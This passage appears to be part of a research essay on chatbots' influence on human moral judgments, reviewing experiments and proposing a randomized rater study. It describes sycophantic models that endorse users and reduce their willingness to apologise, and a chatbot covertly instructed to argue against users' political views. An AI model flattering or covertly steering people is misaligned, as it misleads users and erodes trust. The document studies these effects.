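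Researchers also need to randomize which way the chatbot argues, or use some other safeguard. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* based the direction on the participant's first rating on a nine-point scale of immorality. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The direction was random only if the rating was exactly 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 in the first group and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 in the second.

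Regression to the mean could explain movement in both directions, which a general trend can't. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not anyone has talked to them. If the average rating is 6 and repeated ratings have a correlation of 0.8, a first rating of 7.5 will be followed on average by 7.2, and a first rating of 3.2 by about 3.8. That would account for roughly half of each shift. The scenarios that people discussed with a neutral chatbot had an average first rating of about 5.5, which is close to 6, so they are a poor check on this effect. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

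### Advice from a chatbot and from a person

The first of three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's advice carries more weight than a person's. In it, 189 people in Britain considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. They read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option, and the researchers attributed it at random to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. The direction of the advice moved judgments by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about the same whichever source was named, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

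In the second experiment, 490 people first got help with other problems from what they believed was a new AI adviser. It gave some of them absurd answers, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. It then advised everyone on a moral dilemma, and those who had seen the absurd answers changed their judgments as much as those who had seen good ones. In the third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a recommendation without reasons, while obviously bad reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

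*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) likewise found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in four studies. When the two gave conflicting advice, people relied on its content and how helpful it seemed, not on who had given it. In trolley-like dilemmas, rule-based advice changed choices but utilitarian advice had little effect, unlike in the experiments described above. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had a similar effect to an expert's, though neither readily changed some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions.

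Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* seems to contradict this. Participants agreed less with moral judgments that they believed came from an AI, whether or not they actually came from one. But participants guessed the source themselves, and some may have concluded that a machine wrote an argument because they disliked it. When researchers assign the label at random, as Landes and colleagues did, the label can't depend on what people think of the argument.

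Suppose a mother gives a chatbot's advice about as much weight as her sister's. Asking the chatbot instead of her sister would then change her judgment only when the two would have advised differently. These experiments compare opposite advice, so they measure the effect of the largest possible disagreement between advisers.

### Models without a position of their own

Chatbots often raise considerations without recommending anything, or agree with the user. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested the first case with 200 Americans. Each person wrote advice on three real dilemmas from online forums and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma, three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending a decision. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated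 the considerations.

People who talked to a model moved towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the group that only read, and it was similar for all three models. It had almost disappeared by the end of the next dilemma, typically minutes later.

All three models moved people the same way, and no model leaned the opposite way, so the shift may have come from the models' emphasis or from talking a dilemma through with anyone. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading. Although people moved in a common direction, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's value rankings or advice became more alike.

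The second case, in which the model agrees with the user, is closer to how people ask for help with their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a flattering model or one more willing to challenge them. The flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. After eight rounds of conversation, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better.

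The one-point difference is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the study's margin of error. Part of it may come from the other model making people doubt themselves, since every participant talked to one of the two models. This kind of influence also wouldn't produce convergence, since it can leave both sides of a dispute more confident that they are right.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

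In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what people would talk about, but for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and let people use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. The first group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had the ordinary chatbot, and the third had it for eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

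Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot took, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that the covert argument would change about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21.

Here too, the direction in which the chatbot pushed a person usually depended on that person's earlier view. But people in the ordinary-chatbot groups were just as likely to drift back towards the average, so regression to the mean cancels out when the groups are compared.

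Covert argument had so little effect partly because many users never received any. Basic income never came up for 40% of the first group, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that fits into many conversations and, after five weeks, added an economics story and suggested questions to bring it up more often. Being in the first group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points, so dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 estimates the effect on those who heard it, which is about 0.07. That is still only a fifth of 0.36, so the rarity of the topic can't be the whole explanation.

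The covert arguments were also brief, with about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but their views didn't seem to move any further. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased than the second group did and was less keen to keep using it.

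### Why the effects differ so much

| Experiment | What the model did | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Discussed 20 dilemmas, arguing for one of two opposite theories | 0.90–0.98 at once, 0.53–0.73 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, second study | The same, compared with no chatbot | 0.67–0.77 at once |
| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people think about one dilemma | 0.37–0.51 at once, near zero by the next task |
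| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Argued against a person's view of one policy | 0.36 at once |
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Mentioned the policy when it came up | 0.034 at the end of eight weeks |

The effects vary partly because the researchers compared different things. The gap between two opposite chatbots combines two effects, while the other rows compare a chatbot with no chatbot, an ordinary one or a fixed text. The largest effects also come from studies in which the researchers set the topic and people discussed it at length. Conversation itself seems to make a model more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and found that talking to a model about a political issue was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

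These experiments don't establish that views on moral dilemmas are easier to change than views on policies, though they may be, because few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change, and the experiments on dilemmas also involved more conversation.

The delay before measurement also matters, because effects can fade. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, 59% of the gap in rule-based inclination and 74% of the gap in utilitarian inclination remained after two weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a shift in political views remained after a month. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation about basic income right after it ended, but some covert mentions were already weeks old when their effect was measured.

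### Whether a model can move people and whether it did

All these experiments measure a model's *capacity* to change people's judgments, meaning how far those judgments shift when people get its output under particular conditions. *Attribution* means working out how much of a change that has already happened came from the model. Readers can easily mistake evidence of capacity for evidence of attribution. For example, if an experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade parents that reading a daughter's messages is wrong, and a survey shows that more parents now think so, a reader may conclude that chatbots caused the increase.

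A trial may likewise show that a salty diet raises blood pressure. But if blood pressure in a town rose between 2022 and 2026, the trial doesn't show that salt was the reason. The townspeople may have gained weight while eating no more salt than before. To attribute the rise to salt, a doctor would need to know how much salt they ate during those years.

Attributing a moral change to a chatbot requires similar information: what the model's answers contained, how many people received them and how often, and how long the effect lasted. With random assignment, tracking and common causes can't explain a difference between the groups, but both may have contributed to convergence outside the experiment. In the two equations, an experiment can establish that b is above zero even if tracking or a common cause produced most of the convergence.

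### A rough estimate

Suppose people's average judgment on some issue moved 0.30 standard deviations towards a model's answer between 2022 and 2026. If half of people held the model's view at the start, about 62% would hold it at the end. If ordinary use of AI moved the average by 0.034 standard deviations, it would account for 0.034/0.30, or about a ninth, of the change. Without AI influence, support would have reached about 60.5% instead of 62%. Considering only the margin of error on the 0.034, AI's share of the change could be anywhere from zero to 23%.

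Someone who used the open conversation's 0.36 instead would conclude that AI influence accounts for 120% of the change. They would get this result by treating everyone as if they had just finished a persuasive conversation on the subject, though a share above 100% is possible if other causes pushed people the opposite way.

The one-ninth figure comes from applying an effect on views on one economic policy, measured in 2026, to a moral change that began in 2022. It could be much too high or much too low, as the table shows.

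| Assumption | AI influence, in standard deviations | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks' effect, nothing else | 0.034 | 11% |
| Four years of use, 40% of each shift left after a month, 16% after two, and so on | 0.040 | 13% |
| Four years of use, 40% of each shift permanent | 0.35 | More than all of it |
| Each person's change is passed on, doubling the average | 0.068 | 23% |
| One person in ten has also just had an open conversation | 0.070 | 23% |
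| Only half of people use a chatbot | 0.017 | 6% |

**Years of use** could make one-ninth much too low. Four years contain 26 periods of eight weeks. If each period's shift keeps fading at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for the first month, old shifts fade about as fast as new ones are added, and the total levels off at 0.040. If the part that remains after a month never fades, the total reaches 0.35. None of these experiments followed people for long enough after the conversations to show which total is closer to the truth. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks. This is evidence against steady accumulation, but growth in such a small effect would be hard to detect.

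**Social spread** would also raise the estimate, because the experiment didn't measure changes in participants' friends and relatives. If people give the group's view half the weight when forming their own, the average change doubles.

Openly asking a chatbot for advice may matter more than covert argument. A mother who asks about a quarrel with her daughter, for example, gets a long answer about that quarrel. If one person in ten had recently had a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, the average would rise by 0.036, slightly more than the whole covert effect.

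Other features of the experiment make one-ninth too high. Its chatbot always tried to persuade people of its assigned side, which most chatbots aren't instructed to do. If a chatbot tells 60% of parents that reading the messages is wrong and 40% that it is acceptable, most of its influence cancels out in the average. The researchers also paid people to have ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economics. Many people in the wider population don't use a chatbot at all.

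A better, more direct way to measure the effect of ordinary use is to take AI away from a random half of users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group, and some people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

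Zhao and colleagues don't report moral judgments among their outcomes. The same design could measure them, and the result would reflect the advice people ordinarily get on the subjects they ordinarily raise. Like Italy's ban, it would miss any views people had already taken from a chatbot and kept. The study would also need many more participants. With a single survey at the end, 625 people are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, but detecting a difference of 0.034 would take about 27,000.

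## How a rater programme could tell influence from tracking

A developer could manage with far fewer people than that, because each rater gives many judgments and the developer controls the conditions of the work. Comparing the raters' answers with the frozen 2022 model may already rule out tracking as the cause of the rise from 70 to 82. But the developer can't go back and keep half its raters away from chatbots, so it will never know how they would have judged the cases without using chatbots. It can study the next rise better if it starts before releasing its next model.

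### Cases and first judgments

The developer needs a set of moral cases that it never uses for training. If the raters' verdicts on the original 100 cases helped train the 2026 model, higher agreement on those cases may only mean that the model learned those verdicts. The new set also has to stay offline, or it will end up in pretraining text.

Before the release, all the raters judge these cases, and the developer archives the new model, including its instructions. The developer also records which model-specific positions it will look for later and which way it expects raters to move.

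A few cases should come up twice in the same session. Keswani and colleagues repeated six cases in their kidney study, shuffling the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. If a rater contradicts himself within a session, no chatbot changed his mind in between, so these reversals show how much of any later change in answers is noise.

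People will tolerate this much repetition. In *HorizonBench* (2026), 160 people rated the same 52 personal preferences in seven surveys two weeks apart. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study of kidney cases, people attended up to ten sessions in two weeks. The developer's study would have to run longer than either.

The programme has to use the same rule for excluding raters throughout. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored content about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. If a developer began to exclude inconsistent raters halfway through, judgments would become stricter even though nobody had changed their mind.

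### Two groups of raters

After the first session, the developer assigns the raters at random to two groups. For six months, one group can ask the new model for advice on anything, including moral questions. The other group agrees not to ask any chatbot for advice, at work or at home, and installs software that blocks chatbots. Both groups judge the cases again after three months and after six. The developer then compares how much each group's judgments changed.

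Neither group has access to AI during these sessions, because people readily copy a model's answer when they can see it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions, and by 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. It scored 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar rise in overlap among expert annotators, from 43.9% to 71.5%.

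These studies show what happens while the suggestion is on the screen. The developer needs to know what raters still think when it isn't.

### Private use and supervised sessions

Some raters in the no-AI group will use a chatbot anyway, and some in the other group will hardly use one. The developer therefore needs a log of each rater's exposure, including private use. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a public collection of ratings from 1,500 people, includes a simple version that records how familiar each rater was with language models, whether they had used one directly (1,162 had), and how often. To study moral influence, the developer would also want to know which chatbots raters used, whether they asked about moral questions, and whether a partner or colleague passed on a chatbot's advice.

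Asking raters whether they used AI is not very reliable. In three surveys that Xu and Malkin ran on Prolific, every participant denied using it to fill in the survey, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Chat histories are better evidence, and the Prolific workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues agreed to share theirs. But raters may find it hard to refuse an employer's request for their histories, which may contain private details such as an illness or a failing marriage. An outside research group could hold the histories and give the developer only counts.

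Supervised sessions, at a test centre or on a video call with a shared screen, would deal with pasted answers, but software alone probably won't. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily catch naive use of AI but do little better than chance against AI agents that imitate a whole respondent. Detectors also have no text to examine when a rater gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

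Making AI harder to use helps only partly. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use AI and disabling copy and paste cut estimated use by about half, from roughly 30%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but nobody did in their in-person pilot with 88 students.

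### What the results would mean

The table assumes that the developer uses cases it kept out of training to measure agreement with the archived copy of the model that the first group used.

| Group with access | Group without AI | Accounts left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | A prior trend, a common cause, practice, or AI influence that reached both groups through other people and texts |
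| Rises | Stays the same | AI influence through access |
| Rises by 5 points | Rises by 2 points | AI influence through access for 3 points, and any account in the top row for the other 2 |
| Stays the same | Falls | AI influence that kept people from changing their minds |
| Falls | Stays the same | AI influence that pushed people away from the model's answers |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No sign of influence through access. If a newer model agrees more with both groups, then tracking, a common cause or the developer's own choices changed the model |

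Tracking appears only in the last row, because an archived model can't learn from anyone. To measure tracking, the developer has to look at the next model. The developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it can train several copies of that model that differ only in which human judgments they learned from.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *PRISM-X*. They trained a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings from 2023. Two years later, they asked 530 of the original raters to compare several models blind. After seeing each model's first reply, the raters preferred the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5% of trials and the original Llama in 22%. So training on people's judgments made the model suit them better, although much of the advantage came from its longer replies. The ratings covered conversations on many subjects, so the result doesn't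 measure moral tracking.

### When influenced raters train the next model

Influence and tracking can also happen in turn. Suppose the new model condemns reading a teenager's messages because her privacy matters more than a parent's worry, and this reasoning persuades raters. The same model judges it acceptable to secretly monitor her phone's location. Raters who now accept the principle apply it to location monitoring too, and give the model lower ratings. The developer trains the next model on those ratings, and that model condemns both practices.

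The raters learned the principle from the model, and the next model learned its new application from the raters. On location tracking, the raters' agreement with the archived model would fall, which could look like a reaction against its advice. The developer could investigate by training three copies of the next model with the same text, the same written principles and the same number of ratings:

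- Copy A learns from judgments that raters gave before the release.
- Copy B learns from the latest judgments of the group without AI.
- Copy C learns from the latest judgments of the group with access.

Suppose copy A answers "wrong" on 60% of the held-out cases about privacy, copy B on 64% and copy C on 66%. The 4-point difference between A and B reflects tracking of changes that would have happened without access to the model. The 2-point difference between B and C is the old model's influence, passed to its successor through the raters. Because raters were assigned to the two groups at random, nothing else should produce a consistent difference between B and C. If the developer trains its real model on judgments from raters with access, a third of the 6-point change comes from the previous model.

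This test covers only tracking through ratings. To measure tracking through pretraining text, the developer would have to train copies from scratch on text from different years, which would cost far more. It would also have to train more than one copy on each set of text, since two training runs on the same data can give slightly different models.

### How many raters

Suppose individual judgments match the archived model about 75% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between the groups. It uses the usual 5% threshold for significance and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of independent judgments it needs in each group is about

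16 × (0.75 × 0.25) / 0.03² = 16 × 0.1875 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,300

Fifty judgments from one rater are worth less than one judgment each from fifty raters, because a rater who shares the model's outlook will agree with it on many cases. If the correlation between a rater's judgments is 0.05, the developer has to multiply the total by a design factor:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

The programme therefore needs about 11,500 judgments per group, which is 230 raters judging 50 cases each. Giving each rater 100 cases would only reduce the number of raters to 198 per group, and no number of cases would bring it below 167. Adjusting for the judgments raters made before the release would help more. It could roughly halve the number of raters needed if those who agreed with the model unusually often at the start tend to keep doing so.

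Other problems would increase the number of raters needed. If a third of the no-AI group used chatbots as much as the other group, a 3-point difference would shrink to 2 points, and the developer would need about 520 raters per group. Raters may also drop out. In the kidney study, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions. At that rate, the developer would need to recruit about 700 people per group to keep 230, although regular employees would probably drop out less often.

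The real effect may also be smaller than 3 points. Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of covert argument would change about 1 vote in 100. Detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many raters, about 2,070 per group. A large developer might have that many. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that some projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

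More raters won't make up for having too few cases. If the model's influence varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 50 cases gives an estimate of its average influence over all such cases with a margin of error of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the effect the developer is looking for. One solution is to have different raters judge different sets of 50 cases.

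### Finding people who haven't used AI

The people in the no-AI group would still have lived with chatbots for years. Among the 530 raters in *PRISM-X*, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in November 2023 to 2.1% in September 2025, or about 11 people. Daily use rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Those 11 people couldn't serve as a comparison group because they are too few, are probably unusual in other ways, and have friends who use chatbots.

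The experiment therefore compares more exposure with less, and it can't detect views that both groups had already taken from chatbots. Only judgments recorded before the end of 2022 are free of ChatGPT's influence, and it's too late to collect more of them. But raters haven't yet encountered positions that will first appear in the next model, which is a good reason to record their judgments before every release.

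Raters are also exposed to the model's advice through their job. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT replies. A rater who does this all day may read more of the model's advice than most of its users do. The developer could move the no-AI group to work that involves only human writing, but the groups would then differ in their work as well as in their access to advice. If both groups kept rating replies, the experiment would measure only the effect of access to advice beyond the exposure they already get from rating.

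Raters also talk to one another. Cox's second article mentions Slack channels where contractors ask colleagues for help. To limit talk between the two groups, the developer could assign whole teams to one group or the other, though it would then need more raters, because members of a team tend to judge alike.

### Taking AI away

People who depend on AI may refuse to join a study that could take it away from them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it paid 57 software developers to do tasks with or without AI, chosen at random for each task. More developers than in its earlier study declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though lower pay probably also contributed. Of those who joined, 30–50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without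 it. METR concluded that its data were an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds people up.

A rater programme avoids part of this problem because everybody judges the same cases. But the raters who rely most on chatbots, and who may have been influenced most, could still refuse to join the no-AI group or drop out of it. The developer should compare the groups as assigned, try to get final judgments even from people who broke the rules, and report how many left each group. METR suggests shorter experiments and higher pay, but a short experiment could miss influence that builds up slowly.

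### Planting a view

The clearest marker would be one the developer planted. The developer could instruct the model to tell a random half of the raters with access that a parent may read a teenager's messages only with another adult in the room. If that condition then appeared mostly in this half's judgments, it would almost certainly have come from the model.

The objection to this experiment is that raters may act on the advice, and their children haven't agreed to take part. Raters may also repeat the advice to friends, and the next model could learn it from their ratings. Warning raters that some of the advice is artificial would make the experiment more honest but also make them more wary. Telling them afterwards might not restore their old view, since chatbots built by Lyu and colleagues still affected people's judgments after two weeks.

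A less troubling design assigns raters at random to one of two models that are already public and that answer some moral questions differently. If each group moves towards its own model's answers on those questions, the models influenced them. No rater receives advice that the public doesn't get or has to work without AI. But the comparison can't detect any influence the two models have in common, and they may well agree on most moral questions.

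### What developers and researchers have published

The known rules for raters concern AI use on the task itself and don't cover chatbot use outside work. Cox reports that internal documents forbid OpenAI's contractors from using AI for their work, and that employers have fired several who did. The documents also tell reviewers not to rely on AI detectors. Mercor, which supplies contractors, says its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects.

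Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving raters AI assistance, but warns that a rater given a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In another Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. In their study, 475 people checked sentences without help, while other raters had various forms of AI assistance. Raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. Even the evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice.

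This published baseline comes from raters who worked without AI assistance, but they were judging factual claims. The researchers could recognise over-reliance because they knew which sentences were true, and they would have no comparable answer key for moral cases.

*PRISM-X* comes closest to a public baseline for raters' values. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests that their preferences stayed stable despite a large rise in AI use. But people may readily endorse their own words, and 47% edited them, mostly in small ways. The statements also describe what people want from AI, not how they judge parents or employers.

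Other public data can't fill the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the more widely used collections of ratings, the same person seldom judges the same output twice, so nobody can separate a change of mind from noise. The noise can be extreme. One PRISM rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Reporting standards could cover raters' use of chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state what resources, such as internet access, the people in a human comparison group could use. A similar entry for moral evaluations could give the share of raters who use chatbots, how often they use them, and whether they use the model under test. No developer appears to have published those figures for its own raters, or to have compared the moral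 judgments of raters who have had more and less exposure to chatbots.
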